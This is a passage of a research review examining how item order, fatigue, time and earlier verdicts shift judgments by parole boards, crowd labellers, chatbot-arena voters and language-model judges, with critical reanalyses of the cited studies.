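In *Start order and medal outcomes*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) studied men's finals at three Olympic Games and nine World Championships. They found no significant link between starting order and final rank or medals except on the pommel horse, where gymnasts in the second half of the order had higher execution scores and won more medals. With six apparatuses and several outcomes, one exception could easily be due to chance. The study supports Joustra and colleagues' result for men, although the two datasets may overlap. It did not test their result for women.

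Fatigue is an unlikely cause of drift in a final with only eight routines. If judges held back their top marks early on, scores would rise when most performers are good. The finals also show that drift is not inevitable, which fits Rotthoff's mixed results from qualification rounds.

### The parole board

The best-known evidence for fatigue comes from parole hearings in Israel. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) studied 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days. Two meal breaks split each day into three sessions. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after each break.

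Danziger and colleagues suggest that repeated decisions tire the judges, who then take the easier option of leaving things as they are. Refusals did seem easier, taking 5.2 minutes on average compared with 7.4 for favourable rulings, and the written verdicts were about half as long. But the study did not measure fatigue and could not separate the effects of rest, food and a better mood.

The fall to almost zero also needs qualification. The researchers plotted the first 95% of cases in each session, which gave a fall of about 65 percentage points. With only the first 80%, the fall was about 45 points. Nearly half of the decisions they counted as refusals were postponements, with a new review about a month later on average. A judge may postpone a case because of tiredness, but also because the case is complicated and lunch is near.

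The main dispute is about the order of cases, which was not random. According to Danziger and colleagues, it depended almost entirely on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. They argue that this could not have produced the pattern, because the judge chose when to take a break without knowing the details of the next cases. The prisoners' criminal records and the seriousness of their crimes also showed no pattern that could explain the jump after breaks. In a survey, the lawyers did not seem to know that going early might help.

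Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected in 2011 that prisoners heard soon after a break were more likely to have a lawyer. They also argued that the order of cases could depend on the prison they came from. If prisoners without lawyers have weaker cases or present them less well, release rates would fall during each session even if the judges never tired.

Andreas Glöckner raised a different objection in 2016, that judges may plan their time. A judge who wants to finish by noon might leave a case that looks long until after the break. Since favourable rulings take longer, the last cases before a break would then be mostly refusals.

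A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that a session lasts 60 minutes, that a favourable ruling takes 7.4 minutes and a refusal 5.2, and that 36% of cases deserve a favourable ruling. The judge never tires, and starts a case only if it will finish within the session. Eleven refusals take 57.2 minutes, and each favourable ruling in place of a refusal adds 2.2, so a session can include an eleventh case only if at most one of the eleven rulings is favourable. In sessions that do, the eleventh ruling has only about an 8% chance of being favourable, even though the judge applies the same standard throughout.

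The calculated effect on the last ruling appears only if judges can guess how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues found that judges did not see case details in advance, which is a relevant reply, although a judge may get some idea of a case's length from the size of the file or the presence of a lawyer.

### The reply and the new data

Danziger and colleagues rejected the objection about lawyers in a 2011 reply. Two of them later co-wrote *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025), which analysed new data from the same setting, covering 804 rulings on new parole requests from 2005, 2006 and 2008. The release rate again fell with distance from the last break, but from about 60% to about 30%, whereas in the original study it fell almost to zero. With controls, each later place in the order lowered the chance of release by 1.4 percentage points.

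Meier and colleagues suggest that the drop is smaller because they kept the last cases of each session. They left postponements out of the main analysis, which may also matter, although the result held when they counted postponements as refusals.

The new data confirm that prisoners heard later were less likely to have a lawyer, with a gap of 17 percentage points between the first three cases in a session and the rest. Prisoners with a lawyer were 18 points more likely to get parole, other things being equal, so lawyers would account for about 3 points of the difference in release rates (0.17 × 18). Lawyers can explain part of the decline but probably not all of it. The link between position and rulings also remained when Meier and colleagues reweighted the cases to remove the imbalance in lawyers, and when they compared cases from the same prison.

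If judges put off long cases until after a break, as the time-planning account predicts, cases at the start of a session should last longer, but length hardly changed with position. Leaving out the first three or last three cases of each session made the decline smaller but did not remove it. These results count against time planning as the main cause, though it could still contribute.

It is harder to settle whether the order was close enough to random. According to the 2011 study, it depended on when lawyers arrived, while the 2025 study cites officials who said that the prison service set it at random, with some changes when vans or lawyers were late. Of the twelve characteristics that Meier and colleagues checked, only the presence of a lawyer had a clear relationship with position. But the files may not include everything the judge learned at the hearing.

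One reason for doubt is the paper's own finding that prisoners who appeared later in a session returned to prison more often, by about 1 percentage point per place. Meier and colleagues conclude that longer imprisonment leads to more crime. Taken literally, their estimate means that parole lowers the chance of a return to prison by 64 percentage points for borderline prisoners, although it usually shortens a sentence by only a third. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with an effect as small as about 13 points. The prisoners heard later may instead have been riskier to begin with, in ways the files don't show, in which case some of the extra refusals were sound judgments. Meier and colleagues reply that such hidden differences would have to be more than three times as important as the measured ones to explain away their results.

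The parole studies are therefore reasonable evidence that rulings became less favourable between breaks, but not that fatigue was the cause. The fall from 65% to almost zero is a poor guide to how much a tired rater's verdicts will change.

### Decision fatigue in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 paper is more cautious about the cause than the original was. Meier and colleagues list mental fatigue, general tiredness, hunger and mood as possible explanations and leave the choice between them to future research. Their argument needs only a link between position and release, whatever its cause.

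In other studies, performance or choices changed with time or repetition. Students did worse on tests in the afternoon, and voters were more likely to choose the status quo on items further down a long ballot. The test results are better evidence of fatigue because a wrong answer is clearly an error, while a vote for the status quo may be a sensible choice for someone who knows little about the question.

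Other findings don't fit the simple account that judges refuse more requests as they tire. Plonsky and colleagues found that American asylum judges were less likely to grant asylum earlier in the day, the opposite of the parole pattern. Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta reanalysed the original parole data and found that judges were more likely to release a prisoner after releasing the previous one. They argue that this doesn't fit their formal model of a growing preference for the status quo, though other forms of fatigue could still affect decisions.

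When people rate AI outputs, the likely direction of any fatigue effect depends on which answer takes less effort. If a safety labeller has to explain every "harmful" rating, "safe" is the easier answer, and tiredness would probably lead to missed violations. If the labeller is told to flag anything doubtful, flagging may be easier, and false alarms would increase. A team can check for this by placing responses with known answers at random points in the session and counting missed violations and false alarms separately. A fall in the number of flags would not be enough to show fatigue, since the labeller could have learned to recognise harmless responses.

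## Order effects among people who label data and rate AI outputs

Unlike parole judges and interviewers, paid raters label dozens or hundreds of short items, often for a small fee, and rarely meet anyone affected by their decisions. Their labels still shift with item order and over time, mostly by small amounts. Few researchers have tested this directly with chatbot replies, so most of the evidence comes from older labelling tasks.

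### Yes-or-no labels and translation scores

Mathur and colleagues applied their regression on the previous label to two yes-or-no tasks. In one, workers decided whether one sentence follows from another, in batches of 20. The other was the event-ordering task described earlier, in batches of 10. Excluding workers who gave every item the same label, the coefficient was −0.19 in the sentence task and −0.51 in event ordering.

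These coefficients are changes in log-odds. If a worker has an even chance of labelling an item "yes" after a "no", the chance after a "yes" is about 45% in the sentence task and 37% in event ordering. Workers who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time showed much the same pattern, so carelessness is an unlikely cause. The statistical significance may be overstated because ten workers labelled each batch in the same order, so any chance relation between neighbouring items is counted ten times.

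Scores for machine translations moved the other way. In a study by Mathur and colleagues, workers used a 100-point slider to rate how much of a reference translation's meaning a machine translation preserved. At least 15 workers rated each of 12 batches of 100 translations. The researchers converted each worker's scores to standard deviations from that worker's average. Translations that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a bad one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers only reduced the gap to 0.12, because all 15 had seen the translations in the same order. Someone could lower a rival system's scores by always placing its output after a bad translation.

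The regression suggests a smaller effect, with a coefficient of only 0.030 for good workers. In a bell-shaped distribution, the average of the top third is about 2.2 standard deviations above the average of the bottom third, so this coefficient implies a gap of about 0.07. That estimate is probably too low, given the likely bias in the gold score. But the 0.18 may be too high, because it doesn't control for the quality of the translation being scored. With only 1,200 translations, those that came after good ones may have been slightly better by chance.

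The effect also shrank as competent workers progressed. Mathur and colleagues sorted workers by hidden checks, such as whether they gave deliberately damaged translations lower scores, and estimated the coefficient for each third of the batch:

| Part of the batch | Good workers | Moderate workers | Rejected workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.044 | 0.063 | 0.179 |
| Middle third | 0.032 | 0.034 | 0.173 |
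| Last third | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.225 |

The researchers suggest that good workers were still calibrating their scale at the start, which fits the weaker effect late in German interview sessions. A short batch may therefore show more of the effect than a long one.

In a fourth task, workers rated news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were. Good workers showed no significant order effect. They gave six other ratings between one anger score and the next, which may have weakened any effect, but the dataset may also have been too small to reveal one.

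### Hate speech in batches of fifty

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, analysed labels that 908 people in the United States gave to 3,000 tweets. Each person labelled a batch of 50, and 15 people labelled each batch. Between the first tweet and the fiftieth, the chance of a "hate speech" label fell by about 2.8 percentage points, from roughly 30%, and the chance of an "offensive language" label fell by about 4.5 points, from roughly 60%.

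Labellers might flag fewer tweets as they go because they get bored and stop reading closely, because the many offensive tweets they have just read make an ordinary insult seem mild, or because they learn to tell rudeness from hatred. The study cannot separate these explanations because the researchers shuffled each batch only once, so all 15 people saw each tweet in the same position and after the same tweets. Isolating the effect of context would require keeping a tweet's position fixed while changing the tweets before it.

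The shared order also makes the decline less certain than the reported standard errors imply. They match a calculation that treats all 44,550 labels as independent, although 15 people labelled each tweet in the same position. If a third of the variation in labels comes from differences between tweets, the standard errors should be about 2.4 times as large. The decline would then be about 1.6 standard errors from zero for hate speech, which could be chance, and 2.4 for offensive language, which is harder to attribute to chance.

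Beck and colleagues lean towards fatigue or boredom as the explanation for the decline. They tested five versions of the task, and the decline was significant in five of the ten combinations of version and label, with no pattern that a context effect would easily explain. But fatigue doesn't explain the pattern well either. In one version, people labelled all 50 tweets for offensive language and then went through them again for hate speech. Hate-speech labels fell by almost 6 points during the second pass, as one might expect if people were tired. When the questions were reversed, offensive-language labels fell by less than 1 point during the second pass.

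### The hour, the day and the first label

Microsoft pays people to rate the web pages that its search engine, Bing, returns for a query. In *The Crowd is Made of People*, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) converted the five labels, from "bad" to "perfect", into scores from 0 to 100 and compared the averages for each hour of the rater's local time. The hourly averages ranged from 3.79 points below the overall average to 2.71 above it. Raters were harshest between 2 and 6 a.m. and more generous in the morning and early afternoon. The day of the week made a difference of up to about 2 points, and the pattern varied by country. Raters in the United States gave higher scores at weekends, while those in Spain gave lower scores on Mondays.

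Two versions of the search engine usually differ by at most a few points, so comparing one version's night-time ratings with another's lunchtime ratings could make the worse version look better. The raters were trained, audited and paid by the hour. The hourly pattern remained after Thomas and colleagues adjusted for differences between raters, but pages were not randomly assigned to hours, so the pages rated at different hours may also have differed. Time of day isn't strictly a context effect, but it can make ratings drift with position in a session that runs into the night.

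Scores also rose within sessions, by 1.09 points an hour, and varied less, while raters spent less time on each label. Thomas and colleagues attribute this to mental fatigue, because it is easier to assume that a page is adequate than to check it. But overnight, scores fell the longer people worked, so tiredness doesn't seem to push raters towards a single default.

The first label of a session was also linked to later ones. If it was "perfect", later labels were 47% more likely than usual to be "perfect". Leniency may explain some of this. But labels matched the first one less often as the session went on, until the link levelled off after about ten labels. This is better evidence that the first label had an effect, because constant leniency would not produce such a decline, though slowly changing leniency might.

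Smaller experiments on search results have found order effects in opposite directions. Thomas and colleagues cite one in which people who first saw twenty highly relevant documents rated the next 28 lower than people who had started with poor ones, and another in which a "perfect" first document made people more likely to label the second one "perfect" too. In *The Effect of Class Imbalance and Order on Crowdsourced Relevance Judgments*, Qarout, Checco and Demartini (2016) gave workers 30 documents, only three of them relevant. Workers wrongly marked more of the irrelevant documents as relevant when the relevant ones came last than when they came first. This resembles the way people call more dots blue when blue dots are rare. With equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant documents, order made no significant difference. The experiment used one search topic and only 20 workers per condition,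 so these findings are tentative.

Labels can also change over a longer project. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style in research papers, two annotators unknowingly labelled 80 items twice. One repeated the original label 61 times and the other 67 times. The second annotator called 5.6% of recent items "annoying" in one batch and 10.0% in another batch labelled on a different day, with no trend within either batch. Fitting a straight line to the whole project would have made this difference between batches look like gradual drift.

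Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative or neutral. Over seven batches, their agreement fell from 0.92 to 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement. The average run of identical labels also grew from about 1.4 labels to as high as 1.9, which the researchers read as a sign that the students were labelling without paying attention. But labels drawn at random in their overall proportions would form runs averaging about 1.6, so a small change in the mix of tweets could explain the increase.

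Agreement was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. Later batches took longer, partly because of exams, so the data can't show whether agreement fell because of the delay, less careful work, or both.

### When the original order adds information

To judge some items, raters need to know what came before them. Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues (2019), in *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations*, tested this with 2,574 short clips from recorded monologues, in which 28 speakers answered questions such as what they were most grateful for. One group of crowd workers heard clips from all speakers in random order, while another heard each monologue's clips in their original order. Eight workers rated every clip for how excited and how positive the speaker sounded.

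Ratings of clips heard in their original order were closer to how the speakers said they had felt. The average gap for positivity was about 1.13 points, compared with 1.20 in random order, and the gap for excitement in recordings made outside the exam period was 1.67, compared with 1.82. But workers disagreed with each other slightly more when they heard the clips in the original order. High agreement between raters is therefore poor evidence that removing context has made their ratings more accurate.

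The comparison somewhat favours the original order because speakers reported their feelings once for a whole monologue of about ten clips. A worker who has heard the earlier clips can rate the monologue's general mood even when the current clip sounds different, which is a bias if the goal is to learn how a particular clip sounds.

A rater judging the fourth reply in a chatbot conversation may need to read the first three to understand it, but replies from a different conversation are irrelevant.

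### An AI's suggested label

Many labellers now see an AI's proposed label next to the item and decide whether to accept it. This label is also context, and it can influence their judgement much more than a neighbouring item does.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had crowd workers tag 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines in New York. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. When workers saw no suggestions, the overlap between their tags and GPT-4's was 40%. When other workers saw GPT-4's tags, the overlap was between 81% and 87%, depending on how the interface displayed them. Knowing that the tags came from an AI made little difference.

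The suggestions then distorted an evaluation of the model that had made them. GPT-4's F1 score, which combines missed tags and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1, was 0.47 when measured against the tags of unassisted workers and 0.79 when measured against the tags of workers who had seen its suggestions. The conclusions about New Yorkers also changed, as the number of excerpts tagged for basing decisions on data rose from 4 to 19.

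Some of the accepted suggestions may have been improvements, since tagging is subjective and unassisted workers often disagreed. But the experiment can't show how many, and the higher score is no evidence that the model is better. The workers were also no faster with suggestions.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task with right answers. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly read from company reports, but that the researchers had prepared themselves. The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. This difference had no detectable effect on how participants judged the next seven figures.

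Participants who had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure rejected fewer figures overall. They also wrongly rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not fall. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did. Participants caught 82% of miscopied digits but only 31% of errors that required understanding the accounting rules. Accepting an AI's "safe" label on a subtly harmful reply may be more like missing an accounting-rule error, but the study did not test this.

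### Ratings of chatbot replies

The largest direct test uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt, compare replies from two anonymous models, and vote for either reply, a tie, or "both are bad". A "both are bad" vote is similar to a standalone verdict because it depends on whether the replies are good enough. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed.

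A contrast effect would make people reject both replies more often after seeing a strong model. The website picks the models, not the visitor, which makes this a natural experiment. For each additional 100 points in the rating of the better model in the previous comparison, the share of "both are bad" votes fell by 0.11 percentage points (standard error 0.09). A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. Comparing each voter only with themselves showed a fall of 0.25 percentage points (standard error 0.09), a hint of weak assimilation.

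This is good evidence that the strength of the previous model had very little effect on the next verdict. It is weaker evidence about the effect of an excellent reply, because strong models sometimes write poor replies and the public log doesn't include the text. Visitors also differ from a rater who reads fifty answers in a row, because they write their own prompts and may return hours later.

Over months, however, voters became much harsher. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% overall, and their share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of unchanged models. When Chen and colleagues used network addresses to follow the same voters over time, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. First-time voters also became harsher from month to month. In 2024, though, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed the same.

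A shift in the reference range would explain this well, since better models kept appearing and voters may have come to expect more. But the average quality of models on the site rose almost in a straight line over time, so its effect can't be separated from that of anything else that grew steadily. Voters may also have read more closely or asked questions that the old models handled badly. Controls for prompt language, difficulty and other features lowered the increase only to 1.57 points a month, but they can't capture everything about a prompt. Whatever the cause, a "bad" vote from 2023 doesn't mean the same as one from 2024.

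Presentation can also change raters' verdicts on identical text, though this isn't an order effect. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that replayed chatbot answers won 22% of 474 decisive votes against fresh ones. Raters were also less likely to call the same text complete, and more likely to call it superficial, when it was replayed.

Order effects on safety ratings don't seem to have been tested directly, though researchers often take precautions against them. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), clinicians rated how harmful chatbot replies were from a mental health perspective, one at a time and in random order, with a median of 16 replies per session. The researchers subtracted each clinician's average score, which does not remove the influence of the previous reply. *GrandGuard* (2026), which covers the safety of chatbots for elderly people, randomised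 the order specifically to reduce ordering effects. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) told raters to consider each response on its own merits and apply the same standards throughout. Levari's students got a similar instruction about the dots, but their concept of blue still shifted.

Asking raters afterwards whether fatigue changed their ratings can't replace a test, because they may not notice such changes or may not want to admit them. Of seven people who rated AI-written stories for *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), three reported fatigue. One of them said it would have changed their ratings, and two said "maybe".

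Missing data is one reason for the lack of tests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that the human preference datasets used to train chatbots usually omit what raters had seen before, how long they had been working and when they took breaks.

### What carries over to chatbot ratings

The labelling studies justify some conclusions about chatbot ratings, mainly those that don't depend on the task. If all raters see the items in the same order, they can share an error that averaging their ratings doesn't remove. If they rate one model's replies in March and another's in June, a change in their standards can look like a difference between the models. Showing raters an AI's verdict makes their agreement with that AI nearly useless as a measure of its accuracy, at least when the categories are open to interpretation.

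The direction of an order effect doesn't carry over from one task to another. Previous labels had opposite effects in the yes-or-no tasks and the translation task, and rating chatbot replies differs from both. The replies are longer, and a careful rater may spend minutes on each, which could weaken the rater's memory of the previous reply or allow more time to compare the two.

The sizes of these effects don't carry over to evaluations of AI behaviour either. Hate-speech labels fell by 2.8 percentage points in a task where people flagged about 30% of tweets. A policy-violation rate that starts at 2% can't fall by that much. It might fall by a similar proportion, to about 1.8%, or not at all.

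Researchers could start with existing ratings. The clinicians produced about 500, probably too few to reveal a small effect, but *GrandGuard* has 4,000 labels from randomly ordered items. If there is a record of the order each person saw, researchers could use the same regression as Mathur and colleagues to get a first estimate of order effects in safety labels.

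## Language-model judges: earlier verdicts in the same conversation

A person who labels tweets remembers some of the earlier ones. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so software that scores many outputs in one conversation has to send the whole conversation again each time. The tenth verdict can therefore depend on everything before it:

P(verdict 10 | instructions, outputs 1 to 10, verdicts 1 to 9)

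Developers often use one conversation to judge many outputs because that can be cheaper than opening a new one for each. A separable judge would assess the tenth output using only the instructions and that output. But earlier verdicts in the conversation can affect later ones, separately from the effect of the earlier outputs. When Xie and Alanwar replaced a model's earlier verdicts with those from another batch, 7% to 23% of decisions changed.

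Two better-known tendencies of language models can look similar. One is sycophancy, or agreeing with an opinion the user has expressed, but in a rating conversation the user supplies items and no opinions. The other is copying from labelled examples, where a model favours the label that is most common among the worked examples in its prompt. Sid-Ali Temkit, in *AMEL*, argues that earlier verdicts are different because they appear in full exchanges as the model's own answers. But Temkit wrote most of these exchanges in advance, and a model has no separate record of what it said, so an invented exchange may work much like a labelled example written as a conversation.

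### Threshold priming

The earlier finding comes from relevance judgments, which are scores for how well a document answers a search query. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, had four models score documents from 0 to 3 on ten queries, with 20 trials per query. Each prompt began with four or eight documents that human assessors had scored either 3 or 0. The documents after them were the same in both versions, and assessors had given all of them a 2. These are the average scores that the models gave to the later documents:

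| Model | After four 3s | After four 0s | After eight 3s | After eight 0s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.37 | 1.86 | 1.30 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4 | 1.08 | 1.67 | 1.29 | 2.06 |
| LLaMa2-13B | 1.68 | 2.07 | 1.97 | 2.10 |
| LLaMa2-70B | 1.65 | 2.04 | 1.75 | 1.70 |

Models mostly gave lower scores to documents that followed highly relevant ones. Chen and colleagues call this contrast effect threshold priming, named after a similar effect in human assessors. But LLaMa2-70B showed a slight reversal in the longest prompts, and GPT-4 scored documents higher after relevant ones in two of the three set-ups for a query about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation.

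The experiment put all the documents into one prompt, so the models had already read the later documents before giving their first score. It also cannot separate the effect of the documents from the effect of their scores.

### Invented histories of "yes" and "no"

Temkit put the earlier verdicts in successive turns of a conversation instead. The judges answered three yes-or-no questions: whether code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was healthy. Each question had 21 test items, seven clearly good, seven borderline and seven clearly bad. The judge saw each item alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 invented turns, in which the verdicts were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. With ten repetitions per condition, the experiment took 84,088 calls.

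The twelve models were GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Qwen3.5 4B and Qwen3 30B.

The main measure is a bias score:

bias score = share of target answers after the history − share of target answers alone

The target answer is "yes" for mostly-"yes" histories and "no" for the other two kinds. If a judge says "no" to an item 60% of the time when the item is shown alone and 80% of the time after a mostly-"no" history, the score is +0.2. A positive score after a one-sided history therefore means assimilation.

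The average score was −0.054, which *AMEL* describes as a shift of about five percentage points towards "no". In 15% of the conditions, the most common answer to an item differed from the judge's answer when it saw the item alone. The standardised effect was 0.36 for items on which a judge's answers varied most without any history, and 0.15 for items that always got the same answer. Mostly-"no" histories changed the scores about 1.5 times as much as mostly-"yes" ones, and balanced histories also had a clear effect.

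### Which way the verdicts moved

The reported drift towards "no" doesn't fit the formula. After mostly-"no" histories the average score was −0.113, which means that "no" became less common. Converting all the scores in the same way shows that every kind of history made "yes" more common. The last column does this for borderline items, using the coefficients of Temkit's regression:

| History | Bias score | Change in "yes", all items | Change in "yes", borderline items |
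|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | +11 points | +21 points |
| Balanced | −0.101 | +10 points | +16 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | +5 points | +4 points |

Other results in *AMEL* support this reading. GPT-4.1 Nano classified the comment "This company is terrible and their CEO should be ashamed" as inappropriate all ten times when the comment was presented alone, but as appropriate every time after ten mostly-"no" turns. Temkit also measured the probability of "Yes" as the first word of a code review. Without a history, this probability was 0.13 for GPT-4.1 Nano and 0.14 for Llama 3.2 3B. It rose for both models after either a mostly-"yes" or a mostly-"no" history.

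We therefore can't tell from the average of −0.054 whether the earlier verdicts had any effect. Suppose any history raises the chance of "yes" by 16 points, whatever verdicts it contains. The three scores would then be −0.16, −0.16 and +0.16, and their average would be −0.053, almost exactly what Temkit found.

Comparing the histories with each other is more informative. "Yes" was about 6 points more common after mostly-"no" histories than after mostly-"yes" ones, and the gap was about 17 points for borderline items. This is a contrast effect, as in the relevance judgments: verdicts moved away from the earlier ones. The "stronger pull of no" is actually a larger shift towards "yes".

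One possible reason is that the invented verdicts were accurate, so a mostly-"no" history was also a series of bad items. After several pieces of code with obvious security holes, mediocre code may look acceptable. About 90% of the items were clearly bad in mostly-"no" histories, 50% in balanced ones and 10% in mostly-"yes" ones, and "yes" rose more when the share of bad items was higher. A control experiment is consistent with this explanation. Fifty factual questions with answers, such as one about the capital of France, raised "yes" in code reviews by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Nano and 18 points for Llama 3.2 3B, while fifty balanced verdicts raised it by 30 and 45 points.

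### How secure the other findings are

About 7% of responses contained no clear "yes" or "no", often because the model answered that it depends. The reported effect's standardised size would fall from 0.17 to 0.025, close to zero, if all of these responses had counted against it, and rise to 0.32 if all had supported it. Both extremes are unlikely. DeepSeek V4 Flash is a better check, because only four of its 8,190 responses were unclear and its effect was still 0.20.

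The larger effect on uncertain items is plausible, and the borderline column in the table is consistent with it. Temkit also reports a correlation of 0.47 between a judge's uncertainty and the size of the shift in either direction, but chance accounts for part of that. With ten tries per condition, the "yes" rate for an item that gets "yes" half the time will differ by an average of almost 20 percentage points between two identical conditions.

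The shift was about as large after 5 turns as after 50, both overall and within each kind of history. For Llama 3.2 3B, however, the token probability of "Yes" rose by a further 4 to 13 percentage points between 5 and 50 turns. The experiment had no histories of one to four turns, so it can't show how quickly the effect appears.

Temkit also placed five biased turns at the start, at the end or throughout a history of 45 balanced ones. The bias scores were between −0.36 and −0.39 in all three cases. Temkit concludes that any five biased turns are enough, but the biased turns may have added nothing, because 50 balanced turns gave an average of about −0.38 for the same two models and the same code-review items.

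### Judges that read their own verdicts

In a smaller experiment, GPT-4.1 Nano, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3.5 4B judged all 21 items of a task in one conversation, so the history consisted of their own verdicts. When the clearly good items came first, then the borderline ones, then the clearly bad ones, the share of "no" verdicts rose from 7% near the start to 100% by position 14. When Temkit interleaved items that deserved "yes" and "no", the share showed no trend. *AMEL* suggests that the first order sets off a self-reinforcing loop, and recommends interleaving when separate conversations are too expensive.

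The paper acknowledges that the rise could come from the items themselves, because "no" is the right answer for the last seven. A better test is to compare each verdict with the verdict on the same item judged alone. On average, the fixed order made almost no difference by this measure (−0.015, p = 0.31), while the interleaved order shifted verdicts by −0.116. Temkit interprets the interleaved shift as a move towards "no", but if the score counts "no" verdicts, as it does for balanced histories, it is another move towards "yes".

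Interleaving therefore removed a trend that sorting the items would produce anyway, and average verdicts ended up further from those given in separate conversations. Sorting may still have affected individual verdicts, since shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out in the average. But this experiment gives no good reason to prefer interleaving.

### Scores on display

Sometimes the text a judge reads contains an earlier score for the output under review, for example when a developer has an answer revised and scored again. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether judges anchor on such a score, meaning their own score moves towards it. Eight models rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, in 192,000 attempted calls. In one condition, the researchers told the judge that the text was a revision and gave it a prior score,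 drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4.

Average scores fell for all eight models, and the drop was statistically significant for all but Llama 3.1 8B, whose average fell by only 0.01 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points.

It is less clear whether the number itself caused the drop. All the prior scores were failing ones, so a judge might mark a text down because it had apparently failed before. If the judge were anchoring on the number, a prior score of 1 should lower the new score more than a 3.9 does. In a creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave almost the same scores after either one. In a summarisation task, each extra point in the prior score raised the new score by 0.27 points. Kapetanovic and colleagues didn't test whether high prior scores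 raise new ones.

Labels shown in the prompt can also cause errors. GPT-4.1 sorted 219 marketing messages into three compliance categories and agreed with the human label for 76% of them. When the prompt included a wrong label as an earlier result, agreement fell to 68%. A warning to ignore earlier results prevented the drop in this task, but it did not reduce the shift in numerical scores on the one summarisation text where the researchers tried it.

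Checking the evidence doesn't fully protect a judge either. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes judges that could inspect a database after an AI agent had moved its contents. After seeing a false "expert" verdict, one judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived but still marked the agent's work as a failure.

Some developers use this sensitivity on purpose. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) tests prompts that include a scored example from the same category, to give the judge a fixed point on the scale.

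### Separating the verdict from the item

In most of these experiments, good items came with good verdicts, or a verdict came with no other item at all. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, varied the two separately, on newer models. The models decided on 65 borderline requests, such as refunds for computer games, under paraphrased public policies. Each prompt included three past cases that were near-copies of the request, with a few details changed so that the cases either qualified or did not. The researchers then marked all three "approve", marked all three "deny", or left out the decision. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the following shares of the requests:

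| Recorded decision | Past cases that qualified | Past cases that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44% | 74% |
| None | 33% | 59% |
| Deny | 6% | 29% |

Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by 42 points on average. When the past cases had no recorded decisions, replacing weak cases with strong ones lowered approvals by 26 points. Verdicts therefore moved toward the past decisions (assimilation) but away from the strength of the past cases (contrast). GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same pattern, with shifts of +33 and −21 points. The test of Claude Haiku 5.5 varied only the recorded decisions, used invented policies, and found a shift of +31 points.

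Kramer and Jones found the same two opposing influences in ratings of faces, but a slow drift in the rater's mood could have produced their result. Such a drift can't explain the language-model result, because each decision is a separate call to the model and no mood carries over between calls.

The contrast could be legitimate if strong past cases showed the model what a request lacked, but then it should mainly affect requests that deserve a denial. Three people judged 40 of the requests, and the contrast was about as large for those they would approve (−25 points) as for those they would deny (−23). The margins of error are wide, but the contrast does not seem to be only a correction.

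### Why the direction differs

When the recorded decisions are correct, both influences act and the stronger one determines the direction of the effect. With near-copies, DeepSeek approved 44% of requests after correctly approved cases and 29% after correctly denied ones, so its verdicts shifted toward the earlier ones (assimilation).

Yao and colleagues also used past cases that resembled a different request under the same policy. The effect of the recorded decisions shrank to 9 points, while the effect of the facts was still −22 points with no decisions shown and about −16 points with them. Adding 9 and −16 gives a contrast effect of about 7 fewer approvals per hundred after correctly approved cases than after correctly denied ones. This rough estimate has no margin of error. It is probably the better guide to ordinary rating sessions, where most items are not near-copies, though several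 answers to the same prompt might be.

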